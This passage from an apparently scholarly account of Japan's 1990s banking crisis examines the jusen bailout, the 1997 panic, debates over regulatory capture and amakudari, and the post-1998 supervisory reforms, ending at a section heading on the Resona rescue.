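The losses first became a national scandal because of the *jusen*, seven housing-loan companies that banks and other financial firms had founded in the 1970s. Milhaupt and West (2004), in *The “Jusen Problem”*, explain that no agency regulated these companies directly. The ministry had a vague power to "investigate" them but apparently did not use it until 1991. By 1995, 26 people had served as *jusen* presidents, and ten of them were former ministry officials. Serving officials were reluctant to criticise their former superiors.

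During the 1980s the banks moved into home loans and took the jusen's customers, so the jusen turned to property developers. Jusen lending to companies rose from 15 billion yen in 1980 to 973 billion in 1990, while their lending to individuals fell from 317 billion to 265 billion. The banks that had founded the jusen sent them borrowers too risky for the banks' own books, often in return for a fee. People in the industry widely understood that the banks also made the jusen take over loans that had already gone bad. The jusen therefore helped the banks look healthier than they were.

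The ministry made things worse by accident. In March 1990 it tried to slow the rise in land prices by telling banks not to let their property lending grow faster than their total lending. It also told them to report their loans to property, construction and finance companies. But the ministry set no limit on lending by the jusen, and farm co-operatives, which collected farmers' savings, did not have to report what they lent to finance companies. The co-operatives had plenty of cash, partly because farmers near cities had sold land to developers. That year their lending to the jusen rose from 2.9 trillion yen to 4.9 trillion, and the jusen could pass the money on to developers just as land prices peaked.

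When the ministry finally investigated the jusen in 1991, it found that 38% of their loans were non-performing. It responded with forbearance. In early 1993 it rejected Sanwa Bank's proposal to fully restructure the jusen that Sanwa had founded, and instead arranged ten-year recovery plans for all the jusen. The founding banks stopped charging interest on their loans to the jusen, other banks cut their rate to 2.5% and the farm co-operatives cut theirs to 4.5%. The plans depended on land prices recovering, which they did not. By March 1995 about three-quarters of the jusen's 10.7 trillion yen of loans were non-performing, and even the ministry considered 6.3 trillion yen impossible to recover.

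The co-operatives got the best terms because they could have brought the jusen down. By 1992 they had supplied 5.6 trillion yen of the jusen's 14 trillion in borrowing, and foreign lenders were already leaving. The co-operatives also had millions of members across the country, whose votes mattered greatly to the ruling Liberal Democratic Party. In February 1993 the head of the finance ministry's Banking Bureau gave the agriculture ministry a memorandum on the recovery plans, promising that the finance ministry would guide the parties so that the co-operatives bore no burden beyond the interest cuts. The wording was vague, and the finance ministry had no legal power to guarantee loans, but the co-operatives later treated the memorandum as a guarantee.

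By late 1995, somebody had to absorb 6.4 trillion yen of immediate losses. In an ordinary bankruptcy, every lender would have lost the same share of its money, about half. The next table uses figures from Milhaupt and West to compare that outcome with the plan the cabinet adopted in December.

| Who paid | Loans to the jusen (trillion yen) | Loss if all lenders shared equally | Contribution under the plan |
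|---|---|---|---|
| Founding institutions | 3.5 | 1.75 | 3.5 |
| Other lenders | 3.8 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Farm co-operatives | 5.5 | 2.75 | 0.53 |
| Taxpayers | none | none | 0.68 |

The agriculture minister told the Diet, Japan's parliament, that the co-operatives could not afford more than 0.53 trillion yen, and that even this amount would push 20 of their 47 prefectural institutions into loss. He also said the figure matched the losses that the co-operatives had not yet taken from the 1993 interest cuts. The opposition dismissed both explanations as excuses invented afterwards. Milhaupt and West consider the figure a political compromise.

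A further 5 billion yen for the deposit insurance corporation brought the cost to taxpayers to 685 billion yen. The public was furious because the money appeared to rescue reckless lenders and a favoured lobby. Opposition members staged a sit-in in the Diet, and the debate lasted until June 1996. To get the budget through, the ministry told politicians that dealing with the jusen was enough to keep the financial system stable. Kamikawa calls this account false, since the banks' own bad loans were far larger. The ministry itself had publicly put the financial system's total bad loans at around 40 trillion yen in 1995.

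After the jusen affair, no politician wanted to propose spending more public money on banks. The ministry had presented the jusen as the whole problem, so it could hardly ask for many times as much money a few months later. The Diet did allow the deposit insurance corporation to give more help to banks that took over failed ones, but the corporation could borrow with a government guarantee only to deal with failed credit co-operatives, the smallest lenders. It had no funds to deal with the failure of a large bank.

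### November 1997

The ministry also reassured Prime Minister Ryutaro Hashimoto. He repeatedly asked officials whether the banks could overcome their bad loans and, by Kamikawa's account, concluded from their answers that the problem was not serious. His government raised the consumption tax from 3% to 5% in April 1997 and cut its spending plans. The economy began to shrink, a financial crisis spread across Asia, and falling share prices wiped out part of the paper gains that were supposed to cover the banks' losses.

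The first firm to fail was Sanyo Securities, a medium-sized stockbroker, which collapsed in early November and defaulted on a small loan, about $10 million, from another financial institution. It was the first default ever in Japan's interbank market, where banks and brokers lend to one another for short periods. Lenders who had assumed that the authorities would let no one fail now had to work out which borrower might be next, and they could not trust the published accounts to judge this. Within days they had almost stopped lending to one another.

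Hokkaido Takushoku Bank, one of the country's 20 largest, then ran short of cash. Over a weekend the ministry found another bank to take over its business and announced the deal on Sunday 16 November. The transfer eventually needed 1.8 trillion yen of assistance, about four times what the deposit insurance corporation collected from banks in a year. The corporation had already used up its reserves. On 24 November Yamaichi Securities, one of the four biggest brokers, announced that it would close.

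Two days later a regional bank failed, and depositors began to queue outside other banks in Tokyo, Osaka, Sapporo and at least five more cities. The ministry told banks to hand out numbered cards and move people into meeting rooms, so that passers-by would not see a line and join it. The Bank of Japan sent out huge amounts of cash. Television stations did not show the queues. That evening the finance minister and the governor of the Bank of Japan promised to protect all deposits, and the queues shrank over the following days. An official then in charge of financial stability at the Bank of Japan later wrote that the system had probably never been closer to collapse.

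In January 1998 the ministry reported that non-performing loans at all financial institutions totaled 76.7 trillion yen. Its previous figure, for the end of September, was 21.7 trillion. Most of the increase came from a change of definition, not new losses. Hashimoto was astonished and asked an official how the number could have grown so much.

### Arrests, and 60 trillion yen

The panic made it politically possible to spend public money on the banks. In February 1998 the Diet passed laws that made 30 trillion yen available, and in March the government put 1.8 trillion yen of new capital into 21 banks. No bank had wanted to apply, because applying would have seemed to admit trouble, so the government persuaded some of the stronger-looking banks to apply so that the others could join them. It did not examine the banks' loans strictly, and the new capital was far too little to make them sound.

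While the Diet was debating the laws, prosecutors raided the Ministry of Finance and arrested two bank inspectors whom banks had entertained. They later arrested two more ministry officials and a director of the Bank of Japan, which they also raided. Kamikawa says that officials had leaked inspection dates, or let a securities firm sell a new product before its rivals, in return for lavish hospitality. The finance minister, the ministry's top civil servant, the governor of the Bank of Japan and his deputy all resigned. In April the ministry dismissed two senior officials and disciplined 110 others for accepting entertainment from financial firms, and the Bank of Japan took measures against 98 of its staff.

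The leaks helped banks hide their losses from inspectors, but the entertainment of officials cannot explain everything the ministry kept from the public. The ministry's narrow definition of bad loans and its spring meetings with bankers were normal policy and did not depend on bribery.

The next large bank to fail was the Long-Term Credit Bank, which had lent heavily to property developers during the boom. In June 1998 a magazine predicted its failure. Its share price fell to less than a quarter of its level in May, and customers withdrew their money. The government tried to arrange a merger in the old way. Hashimoto's successor, Keizo Obuchi, appealed to a stronger bank, which refused. A new supervisory agency, separate from the ministry, judged the bank insolvent despite the ministry's opposition, and the government nationalised it in October. A later assessment found that its debts exceeded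 its assets by 2.7 trillion yen, or 11% of its total assets.

That same month the Diet doubled the available public money to 60 trillion yen, about 11% of Japan's annual output and nearly 90 times the sum that had caused such anger in 1996. It set aside 25 trillion yen to add capital to banks that were still operating, 18 trillion to deal with failed banks and 17 trillion to protect depositors. In March 1999 major banks received 7.5 trillion yen of public capital, and the immediate crisis subsided. Japan's rescue packages had provided troubled financial institutions with $399 billion by 2009, of which the authorities had recovered $195 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Global Financial Crisis* (2009).

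## Was this capture, or did the ministry have no better choice?

After prosecutors arrested two bank inspectors in 1998, much of the Japanese press blamed the banking crisis on collusion between the ministry and the banks. Himino thinks instead that officials understood the problem by 1992 but had neither the legal powers nor the money to deal with it. Some political scientists blame the politicians, who relied on the support of small banks and farm co-operatives. Keeping officials at a distance from banks is the right remedy if collusion caused the delay in dealing with the problem, but it would not have shortened the delay if officials lacked the powers to act.

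### Did retired officials make banks riskier?

Researchers have tested the collusion theory mainly on amakudari, because there are records of which banks hired which officials. In *Did amakudari undermine the effectiveness of regulator monitoring in Japan?* (2001), Akiyoshi Horiuchi and Katsutoshi Shimizu studied data for 1977–92 on more than 120 regional and former mutual banks and about 200 retired officials. Hotori reports that their results suggested that ties to retired officials allowed banks to take more risks.

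Such a link does not prove that the officials caused the trouble. Banks that were already weak may have sought out officials, or the ministry may have sent officials to them. Tokuyo City Bank in Sendai was already in serious trouble in 1990, when the ministry unofficially asked Kunio Otani, a former head of inspection, to become its president. It failed in 1997. At Hyogo Bank, a former chief examiner from the Bank of Japan became president in 1981, but his predecessor stayed on as chairman and kept control. The bank's lending grew by 16% a year in 1985–90, twice the average for former mutual banks. Hotori, who recounts both cases, blames Hyogo's failure mostly on the chairman.

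In *Monitoring the Monitors* (2002), van Rixtel and Hassink tested three explanations for the appointments. If they were simply a reward for loyal officials, a bank's condition should not have affected whether it took in a retiree. If the ministry used retirees to watch over weak banks, troubled banks should have taken in more of them and then lent more carefully. If banks were buying influence, troubled banks should also have taken in more retirees, but their risky lending should then have increased.

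The data matched the last prediction. Banks took in more retirees after their profits fell, and then lent more to risky industries. Their profits also rose, but that does not show better management, because risky loans usually pay more interest until they go bad. Van Rixtel and Hassink concluded that troubled banks bought influence so that they could take more risks.

The data are stronger evidence against monitoring than for bought influence. An earlier version of *Monitoring the Monitors* reported the same increase in risky lending and concluded only that it cast doubt on monitoring. Another possibility is that depositors and other lenders took a former official on the board as a sign that the government would not let the bank fail. They may then have trusted the bank with more money, even if the ministry did it no favours. A more direct test would compare how often the ministry inspected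 banks with and without retired officials, and what it did about the problems it found.

Hotori disputes the collusion theory. He names only one earlier dissenter, Saito, who blamed supervisors for making little use of what examiners had found. Hotori's own evidence comes from three regional banks that former heads of inspection, or other retired officials, ran during the boom. Two of the former heads came from the ministry and one, at Oita Bank, from the Bank of Japan. These are yearly averages for 1985–99:

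| Bank | Growth in loans | Loans as a share of deposits | Capital as a share of assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joyo | 5.4% | 74.9% | 4.0% |
| Oita | 5.3% | 72.9% | 3.2% |
| Nishi-Nippon | 5.4% | 84.5% | 3.8% |
| All regional banks | 5.9% | 77.5% | 3.7% |

Hotori calls all three banks relatively conservative. But the differences are small, and Oita had less capital, and Nishi-Nippon lent out more of its deposits, than average. The 15-year averages also mix the boom with the bust, so a bank that lent freely in the 1980s and cut back sharply in the 1990s could look careful.

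The banks' behavior during the boom is more persuasive. Joyo told its branch managers in early 1990 to stop increasing their lending. Oita refused to finance the holiday resorts that the government was promoting, apart from a Hello Kitty theme park, which made money. But Hotori relied partly on interviews with the banks' former presidents, who had reason to remember themselves as prudent. He also left out the former mutual banks, which generally took more risks and performed much worse. His cases show that a retired official did not necessarily make a bank reckless, but three banks are too few to show what usually happened.

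Amakudari cannot explain the whole crisis. The large city banks had almost no ministry retirees, yet one of them, Hokkaido Takushoku, failed. The Bank of Japan privately estimated in early 1992 that the 21 biggest banks held most of the bad loans. These banks needed retirees less because their MOF-tan saw serving officials almost every day. Studies that count retired officials on boards miss this kind of influence.

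One case does show a bank hiring a former official for his influence. In 1971 Sanwa Bank asked Keiichiro Niwayama, who had headed the inspection department a few years earlier, to become president of a new jusen to help the company get its licence from the ministry smoothly. Hotori does not count this as amakudari because the ministry played no part in the appointment. That makes the case better evidence on the question of capture, because the initiative came entirely from the bank.

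### Why the ministry was afraid to act

By 1992 officials privately estimated the banks' bad loans at 30–50 trillion yen, while the banks' capital was only about 30 trillion. According to Himino, trying to clean up the loans could have made things worse, because banks would have had to sell the land pledged as collateral. Large sales would have pushed land prices down further, and more loans would have gone bad.

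The banks also owned many shares in their customers. The Nikkei share index had fallen from 38,915 at the end of 1989 to 14,194 on 19 August 1992. That summer the ministry calculated that some banks would owe more than they owned if the index fell below 12,000, and many banks would if it fell below 10,000, even before they admitted any losses on bad loans. Closing a jusen was dangerous too, because lenders might have pulled their money out of the others.

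The law gave the ministry few ways to limit the damage. From 1986 the deposit insurance corporation could help a sound bank take over a failed one, but it could spend no more than the cost of paying off the insured depositors. If the losses were larger, officials had to persuade other banks or local governments to make up the difference. No public money was available to strengthen a weak bank that had not yet failed. Himino estimates that a quick clean-up would have taken tens of trillions of yen, when the government's annual budget, excluding debt payments, was 56 trillion.

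Asking the Diet for the money might have started a panic. In 1927, debate over a government bill to deal with banks' bad loans revealed how weak some major banks were, and depositors began a run before the bill passed. When a large bank got into deeper trouble, the government tried to rescue it by emergency decree, but the Privy Council, which advised the emperor, refused to approve the decree. A much worse run spread across the country, and the government had to suspend payments for three weeks. An emergency session of the Diet then approved a rescue in five days.

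The ministry studied this episode closely in 1992 and used it as a guide. It decided to let banks work off their losses gradually, and to ask for new powers and money only if that failed and depositors realised they were in danger. This avoided the mistake of 1927, but meant that the ministry would ask for help only once a crisis was close.

The ministry's fear was plausible. In 1997 the International Monetary Fund advised Indonesia to close 16 distressed banks before the country had a proper system for protecting depositors. According to Himino, this led to a major bank run and the collapse of the financial system. Himino, who had been a financial regulator since the 1980s, is partly defending his own profession, but the Indonesian case supports his view that the order of steps matters.

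### The alternatives of 1991–93

The Bank of Japan knew the same facts but came to a different conclusion. In May 1990 it set up a department for financial stability, and two of its leaders went to ask American and European authorities how they handled failed banks. By January 1991 a team at the Bank had agreed on an approach. When a bank became insolvent, a sound bank should take over its business, with help from the deposit insurance corporation if necessary and loans from the Bank of Japan. Depositors would keep their money, but shareholders would bear losses and the managers would lose their jobs.

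The ministry objected that land and share prices might recover, making an insolvent bank solvent again, and that closing it would then have shocked the country needlessly. It also argued that if prices kept falling, the entire banking system might become insolvent, leaving no sound banks to take over the others. This argument supported waiting whichever way prices moved, but it left out the possibility that some banks would fail while others stayed sound enough to absorb them. This happened at first, although sound banks became increasingly hard to persuade, and from 1994 the authorities set up new banks to take over some of the failed ones.

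In August 1992 share prices fell so quickly that Prime Minister Kiichi Miyazawa considered closing the Tokyo Stock Exchange. The governor of the Bank of Japan, Yasushi Mieno, told him that it was time to put public money into the banks. Mieno warned that the ministry's officials would never propose this, so Miyazawa would have to order it himself. At the end of the month Miyazawa told members of his party that he was prepared to use public money if necessary, provided banks disclosed their bad loans.

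Miyazawa's party had won an upper house election only the month before, but his proposal collapsed almost immediately. The ministry's top civil servant publicly ruled out using public money. Business leaders rejected the idea, and the chairman of the Bankers' Association said that banks would deal with their problems themselves. Miyazawa gave up the plan. In October 1998, after returning as finance minister, he told the Diet that he had failed to win over public opinion and that no "major surgery" was possible without public support.

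The Bank of Japan tried again in May 1993, sending the ministry a formal proposal for dealing with failed banks, this time with public money. The proposal assumed that bad loans came to 30–50 trillion yen, so it did not underestimate the problem. The ministry still preferred to wait.

Himino concludes that the public was not ready, and thinks Miyazawa made matters worse by speaking without political preparation. Later events suggest that voters disliked rescues. *The Electoral Foundations of Japan's Financial Politics* (Rosenbluth and Thies, 1999) reports that 90% of respondents to a newspaper poll during the jusen debate of 1996 opposed using taxpayers' money.

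But the opposition that Himino describes in 1992 came from officials, business leaders and bankers rather than from voters. Bankers had an obvious reason to refuse help that required them to disclose their bad loans. The ministry's published figures had made the problem look manageable, so the public had little reason to think a rescue was necessary. Officials had therefore helped create the public opinion that later constrained them. They could reply that a truthful figure might have started a run, which was a serious risk while the authorities had no way to stop one.

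### Small banks and the farm vote

The ministry also had to answer to politicians. Until 1993 Japan elected its lower house from districts that mostly had three to five seats, but each voter could choose only one candidate. To win a majority, the ruling Liberal Democratic Party had to run several candidates in most districts. They competed against one another, and could not do so on the party's programme because they all shared it. In a four-seat district, just over 20% of the vote guaranteed a seat. Rosenbluth and Thies argue that candidates built up this share by doing favours for organised local groups.

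Small banks were one of these groups. They operated in every district and had close ties to local business and political leaders. Stricter safety rules, such as higher capital requirements, would have been hard on them. According to Rosenbluth and Thies, the ministry tried to introduce such rules in 1967, in 1977 and with the Banking Act of 1982, but politicians rejected them each time. Japanese banks typically had capital worth 2–4% of their assets, compared with 8–10% at American banks. The large banks did not mind protecting small banks because they profited from the protection too.

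This explanation also fits the lenient treatment of the farm co-operatives in the jusen affair. Local political bosses headed many of them. The law made their directors personally liable for losses caused by negligence, so these bosses had their own money at stake when they asked members of the Diet for help.

One possible test is the electoral reform of 1994, when the Diet replaced the old districts with single-member seats and party lists. The change should have made politicians care more about the average voter. As evidence that it did, Rosenbluth and Thies point out that in June 1996 the banks that had founded the jusen agreed, under government pressure, to set up a fund of more than 1 trillion yen to offset the cost to taxpayers.

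The timing does not fit the theory very well, because the co-operatives secured their favourable terms in December 1995, more than a year after the reform. Rosenbluth and Thies explain that many of the party's urban members had left in 1993, so it depended more than before on farmers. That is plausible, but a theory that can explain both the favour to farmers and the pressure on banks is hard to test with a single case. When they wrote, Japan had held only one lower-house election under the new rules. The need for local votes also does not explain why the ministry was so patient with the biggest banks.

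The political scientist Jennifer Amyx gives more weight to informal ties in *Japan's Financial Crisis* (2004). She argues that the ministry's networks of contacts among bankers and politicians had once helped it make policy but paralysed it in the 1990s, when coalition governments had replaced long single-party rule and supervisors needed much more information to judge the state of the banks. On this account, the old arrangements could fail without anyone paying for a favour, because the ministry had relied on private conversations for so long that it had few other ways to find out about losses or make banks deal with them.

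### What if Japan had cleaned up its banks in 1992?

The case against the ministry holds only if acting earlier would have been better. The nine other countries in Himino's comparison, where the crisis came sooner, offer a rough check. The losses below are four-year totals, as a percentage of each country's trend annual output.

| Country | Start of crisis | Years since property prices peaked | Output lost |
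|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 2008 | 1 | 107.7% |
| Finland | 1991 | 2 | 69.6% |
| Japan | 1997 | 6–7 | 45.0% |
| Spain | 2008 | 1 | 38.8% |
| Denmark | 2008 | 0–1 | 35.0% |
| Sweden | 1991 | 0 | 32.9% |
| United States | 2007 | 0–1 | 30.0% |
| Netherlands | 2008 | 0 | 26.1% |
| United Kingdom | 2007 | 0 | 25.3% |
| Norway | 1991 | 3 | 5.1% |

Japan lost more than most of these countries, but Ireland and Finland lost much more after fast crises. Norway had the second-longest wait, after Japan, and lost the least. The ten cases differ in too many other ways to show whether delay is harmful. The measure also understates Japan's loss, because it starts with the crisis and leaves out the slow growth between 1991 and 1997.

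Himino therefore looks at Japan's losses. Between 1992 and 2004, companies outside finance recorded exceptional losses of 284 trillion yen, about 60% of a year's national output. Banks lost 96 trillion yen on loans. The deposit insurance corporation spent 19 trillion yen on failed banks, and taxpayers bore 10 trillion of this. These sums overlap because banks' loan losses usually result from their borrowers' losses.

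He doubts that acting in 1992 would have reduced these losses dramatically, because most of the bad investments had already been made. In the six years to March 1992, companies outside finance had bought land worth 123 trillion yen and added 141 trillion yen of shares, buildings and equipment, a total of 264 trillion, which is close to the 284 trillion they later lost. Property, construction and distribution companies had increased their bank debts by 112 trillion yen, not far from the 96 trillion that banks later lost.

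The match shows that the boom was large enough to account for losses on this scale, but it does not show how much the delay added. If the losses had come only from what companies bought in those six years, all of it would have had to become worthless. Some of the later losses came from assets companies already owned, and some from decisions they made after 1992, such as borrowing more to pay interest.

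Himino also imagines how an early clean-up might have gone, though he warns that no such exercise can be reliable. In his scenario, the ministry and the Bank of Japan inspect the banks and publish the true losses. Share prices collapse and many banks turn out to be insolvent. Foreign lenders stop lending to Japanese banks, which have to sell their dollar assets quickly, disrupting markets around the world. Depositors queue outside branches, as they did in 1997, and the government guarantees all deposits and puts in public money. Bankruptcies, unemployment and suicides rise as they did after 1998, but several years earlier.

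Himino thinks the country would probably have been better off if the government had kept control. Failing companies would have closed sooner, and healthy ones would have faced fewer "zombie" competitors. Fewer young people would have entered the job market during the long hiring slump. Unemployment among people aged 15 to 24 rose from about 4.5% in the early 1990s to nearly 11% in early 2002, and many who started work in these years remained at a disadvantage.

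The danger of an early clean-up was that the government might have lost control. By 1997 banks had absorbed about half of the loan losses they would eventually take, whereas in 1992 they would have faced almost all of them at once. Taxpayers would probably have paid more, since the insurance corporation would have had fewer years of premiums to draw on. Himino concludes that an early clean-up could have reduced the overall harm if the government had had a strong system for protecting depositors and supporting banks. The ministry's defence therefore depends on why Japan lacked such a system in 1992 and why it took until 1998 to build one.

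### Which explanation fits best?

Each explanation makes predictions about how banks, officials and politicians should have behaved.

| Explanation | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Banks bought lenience | The ministry is easiest on banks with the closest ties and does what banks want. | Partly holds. Banks with retired officials took more risks, but the ministry was patient with nearly all banks and sometimes more patient than they wished. |
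| The ministry lacked powers and money | Officials seek the powers they need, and the authorities act once they have them. | The second half holds. The authorities dealt with 63 failed institutions before the full set of powers existed in October 1998 and 117 more by March 2002. |
| Politicians protected their supporters | Small banks and farm co-operatives get the best terms. | Holds for the co-operatives, but does not explain the treatment of large banks. |
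| Officials feared blame | They hide losses and delay, whether or not banks want them to. | Holds, but rests on little direct evidence of motive. |

Sanwa's experience counts against the simplest version of the collusion theory, that the ministry did whatever banks wanted. In spring 1992 Sanwa's researchers wrote a secret memorandum about the jusen that Niwayama had once headed. By Rosenbluth and Thies's account, the researchers found that 31.4% of the jusen's loans were more than six months behind, although it had reported a profit. They recommended writing down the loans or even closing the company. Sanwa proposed a full restructuring, but the ministry turned it down. Other lenders to the jusen, however, had reason to oppose the plan.

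Fear of blame explains this refusal better. Himino cites an account of late 1997, when the ruling party began to discuss public money, in which Banking Bureau officials expected to be "hanged, drawn, and quartered" if the debate went ahead. Their fear proved justified in January 1998, when the governing parties formally agreed to split up the ministry a day after it sent its rescue bills to the Diet. Officials also changed jobs so often that each could hope the losses would come out under a successor. An official with no ties to any bank would have had the same reasons to delay.

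The evidence still meets much of the standard that Carpenter and Moss set for a finding of capture. The Bank of Japan's proposals show that informed people at the time thought the public interest required earlier action. Banks also tried to influence the ministry through hospitality and appointments like Niwayama's. But there is no proof that this influence caused much of the delay, since the ministry had strong reasons of its own to wait. The evidence therefore supports a finding of at most "weak" capture for the decisions of 1992.

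The industry's influence is easier to see in earlier decades. The risk of frightening depositors, as in 1927, arises only when banks are already weak. In the 1960s and 1970s, the government could have sought higher capital requirements and a procedure for failing banks without that risk. It had proposed such a procedure in 1957, but the financial industry fought the bill until it lapsed. Politicians who depended on small banks later rebuffed the ministry's attempts at stricter rules. Himino offers the ministry's lack of powers as an alternative explanation to capture, but the ministry lacked those powers partly because the industry had succeeded in keeping it weak.

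## What did Japan change after 1998, and did it work?

By October 1998 the Diet had given the authorities money and legal powers to deal with failing banks, so officials could admit losses without fearing a panic they had no means to stop. Other reforms in 1998–99 changed who supervised the banks, how banks counted their bad loans, and when supervisors had to act.

### A separate supervisor

The Financial Supervisory Agency opened in June 1998 and took over the supervision of banks, insurers and securities firms from the Ministry of Finance, where supervision had been a secondary task. Kamikawa explains that the ministry's Budget Bureau dominated appointments, and that officials with no financial experience sometimes got senior posts in the financial divisions because the Budget Bureau had no suitable place for them. The banks' MOF-tan, the employees who handled relations with the ministry,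 then taught them the job. A separate agency could train specialists, and it had no record of its own to defend. Shimizu and Kushida (2013), in *Syncretism*, attribute the financial reforms of these years to party leaders who feared losing elections and overrode the financial industry's objections. In July 2000 the agency also took over financial policy and became the Financial Services Agency.

The new agency had 403 staff at its headquarters to supervise the financial industry of the world's second-largest economy. According to Himino, it could not take experienced regulators whom banks had entertained, so some of its leaders knew little about supervising financial institutions. It was even short of paper and pencils. Excluding the entertained regulators made the agency more credible but left it with less expertise in the middle of a crisis. The number of inspectors at headquarters and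 local offices then grew from 620 in March 1999 to 886 two years later, three times the number of inspection staff in 1989.

Prime Minister Hashimoto told the agency's first head, the former prosecutor Masaharu Hino, to review banks' conduct after the fact instead of guiding it in advance. Under the old practice, ministry officials had in effect settled a bank's results with its executives each spring. An official who later found fault with the accounts would have been criticising a decision the ministry had helped make. Reviewing conduct after the fact removed this conflict of interest, but it also meant officials might learn of some problems later.

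Another weakness of the old system was that supervisors sometimes made little use of what examiners found. Hirofumi Gomi, who ran the new agency's inspections, told his staff on the opening day, "You are radiographers and your responsibility is taking accurate X-rays." He said that others would make the diagnosis and that inspectors should forget about the consequences of their findings. An inspector who worries that an honest report may lead to a bank's closure has a reason to find less, and Gomi's instruction was meant to remove that worry. It could not ensure that the inspectors' superiors would act on the reports. When Sakura Shiga, who headed the international division, learned on a trip abroad that the agency was considering forbearance, he faxed an angry protest to Tokyo, and his division kept a copy on its wall for years.

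### Stricter counting of bad loans

Under the old rules, banks reported a loan as non-performing only if payments were more than six months late or the interest rate was below the Bank of Japan's official discount rate. The new rules, modelled on American ones, lowered the limit to three months and counted loans charging less than the market rate. The major banks' bad loans at the end of March 1998 came to 16 trillion yen under the old definition and 22 trillion under the new one. Banks also had to publish figures for their whole group, with penalties for breaches, which made it harder to leave bad loans with an affiliated finance company.

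Provisions against doubtful loans became compulsory in 1998. In addition to the 70% minimum for the unsecured part of doubtful loans, the authorities set a minimum of about 15% for less troubled "substandard" loans. Banks no longer needed permission to make provisions and became responsible for judging their own losses. According to Himino's figures, the banks' annual losses on bad loans rose from 8 trillion yen in the 1997 financial year to 13 trillion in 1998 and 14 trillion in 1999.

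### Prompt corrective action

The ministry had been free to wait when a bank got into trouble. Under prompt corrective action, the supervisor must take set steps when a bank's capital falls below set levels. The ministry itself proposed the rule in 1995, and the Diet passed the law in 1996. The rule took effect in April 1998 for banks with international business and a year later for the rest. *Japanese Banking Regulations under a Series of Financial Crises Since the 1990s* (Yamori, Kondo and colleagues, 2012) sets out the steps as they later stood, with capital measured as a percentage of a bank's loans and other assets, weighted by risk.

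| International banks | Domestic banks | What the authorities order |
|---|---|---|
| Below 8% | Below 4% | Draw up and carry out a plan for improvement |
| Below 4% | Below 2% | Limit or stop dividends and directors' bonuses |
| Below 2% | Below 1% | Raise capital, shrink the main business, merge or give up banking |
| Below 0% | Below 0% | Suspend some or all business |

The rule works only if banks value their loans honestly. Suppose an international bank has 90 billion yen of capital and 1,000 billion yen of risk-weighted assets, a ratio of 9%. It then finds that 50 billion yen of its unsecured loans are doubtful. If it sets aside 3% of their value, its ratio stays at about 8.9% and the rule requires no action. If it sets aside 70%, its capital falls to 55 billion yen and its ratio to about 5.7%, so the authorities must demand a plan. Without the stricter loan-loss provisions, many weak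 banks would not have triggered the rule.

Banks reacted before the rule took full effect. Nakashima and Ogawa (2021), in *The Impacts of Strengthening Regulatory Surveillance on Bank Behavior*, compared 116 listed banks in the 1996 and 1997 financial years, the second a trial period for the rule. Capital ratios rose, but lending and market value fell, with larger falls at highly profitable banks and those with little capital. In their model, stricter enforcement can cause a shortage of credit and more bank failures in the short run, but it makes banks safer in the long run, once they have built up capital. The study controls for the state of the economy and borrowers' demand for loans, but the panic of November 1997 fell in the trial year and would also have led weak banks to lend less.

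### Why bad loans kept rising

The public capital that major banks received in March 1999 calmed the markets. Kamikawa thinks it also delayed the clean-up, because the authorities treated all the large banks as sound. The banks would have to repay the money, so they could not use it to write off loans. Bad loans at all banks rose from 33.6 trillion yen in March 2001 to 43.2 trillion a year later, according to the Financial Services Agency's *The Status of Non Performing Loans* (2002). The agency attributed the increase partly to the weak economy and partly to stricter assessment.

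In September 2001, three years after the reforms began, a large supermarket group failed. Investors had been trading its bonds far below their face value, yet neither the new rules nor the new inspectors had made its banks class their loans to it as doubtful.

The agency responded that October by starting special inspections of 13 major banks. Inspectors normally checked a bank's loan assessments after it had published its accounts, but this time they discussed large loans with the bank while it was still preparing the accounts. They chose borrowers whose share prices, credit ratings or other indicators had changed sharply, so a bank could not keep a troubled customer out of the review by calling it healthy. The Financial Services Agency's *Results of the Special Inspections on Major Banks* (2002) reports that inspectors downgraded nearly half of the borrowers they examined, which contributed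 to bank losses of 1.9 trillion yen. Inspectors repeated the exercise in early 2003, and *Costs for bad loans climb 1.3 trillion yen* (The Japan Times, 2003) reports the results.

| Special inspections | Borrowers examined | Their loans (trillion yen) | Borrowers downgraded | Their loans (trillion yen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2001 – April 2002 | 149 | 12.9 | 71 | 7.5 |
| January – April 2003 | 167 | 14.4 | 27 | 2.4 |

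The banks' annual reports of May 2003 showed fewer bad loans and smaller losses, despite the closer scrutiny. Himino concludes that the first round had already identified the bad loans properly. He worked at the agency, but the smaller number of downgrades in 2003 also supports his conclusion.

In *A Review of Japan's Bank Crisis from the Governance Perspective*, Hanazaki and Horiuchi (2002) thought the agency was probably letting banks, as the ministry had, understate their bad loans so they could write them off gradually out of profits. They called the government's plan to eliminate bad loans by the 2004 financial year unrealistic.

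### The Takenaka plan

In September 2002 Prime Minister Junichiro Koizumi replaced the minister for financial services, Hakuo Yanagisawa, with Heizo Takenaka, who was already his economic policy minister. A month later Takenaka's team announced the Financial Services Agency's *Program for Financial Revival* (2002). It aimed to cut the share of major banks' loans that were non-performing from 8.4% in March 2002 to about half that by March 2005. Among other things, the agency would:

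- have major banks base provisions for large troubled borrowers on the payments they could realistically expect, valued in today's money;
- make different banks classify the same large borrower consistently;
- publish the total gap between the banks' own figures and the inspectors', and issue orders to banks that failed to narrow their gap without good reason;
- examine more strictly the expected tax savings that banks counted as capital.

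In November 2002, the Financial Services Agency published for the first time the gap between major banks' assessments of their loans and its inspectors' assessments. According to *The Gap between Major Banks' Self-Assessment and the Result of FSA's Inspections* (2002), 15 major banks had classed 34.6 trillion yen of their loans as bad or riskier than normal in the first round of inspections. Inspectors put the figure at 47.0 trillion, 36% higher. By the end of the second round, in May 2003, the gap had narrowed to 10%. An agency official credited the Takenaka plan, according to The Japan Times' *Banks and FSA draw closer on loan estimates* (2003).

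The dates suggest that much of the improvement came before Takenaka took office. The November 2002 figures already covered five banks from the second round, and their gap was 14.5%. Inspectors had taken those banks' figures from September 2001 or March 2002. Five banks may not be typical, but the timing fits Gomi's recollection that bankers' attitudes had clearly changed by the end of 2001, during the first special inspections.

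Takenaka's main contribution may have been to make people believe the figures. He argued openly with the presidents of the big banks and dismissed earlier policy as "never-landing". Himino thought this hostility helped convince investors that the agency was no longer protecting anyone. Gomi, who served under both ministers, saw no contradiction between their policies.

### The Resona rescue

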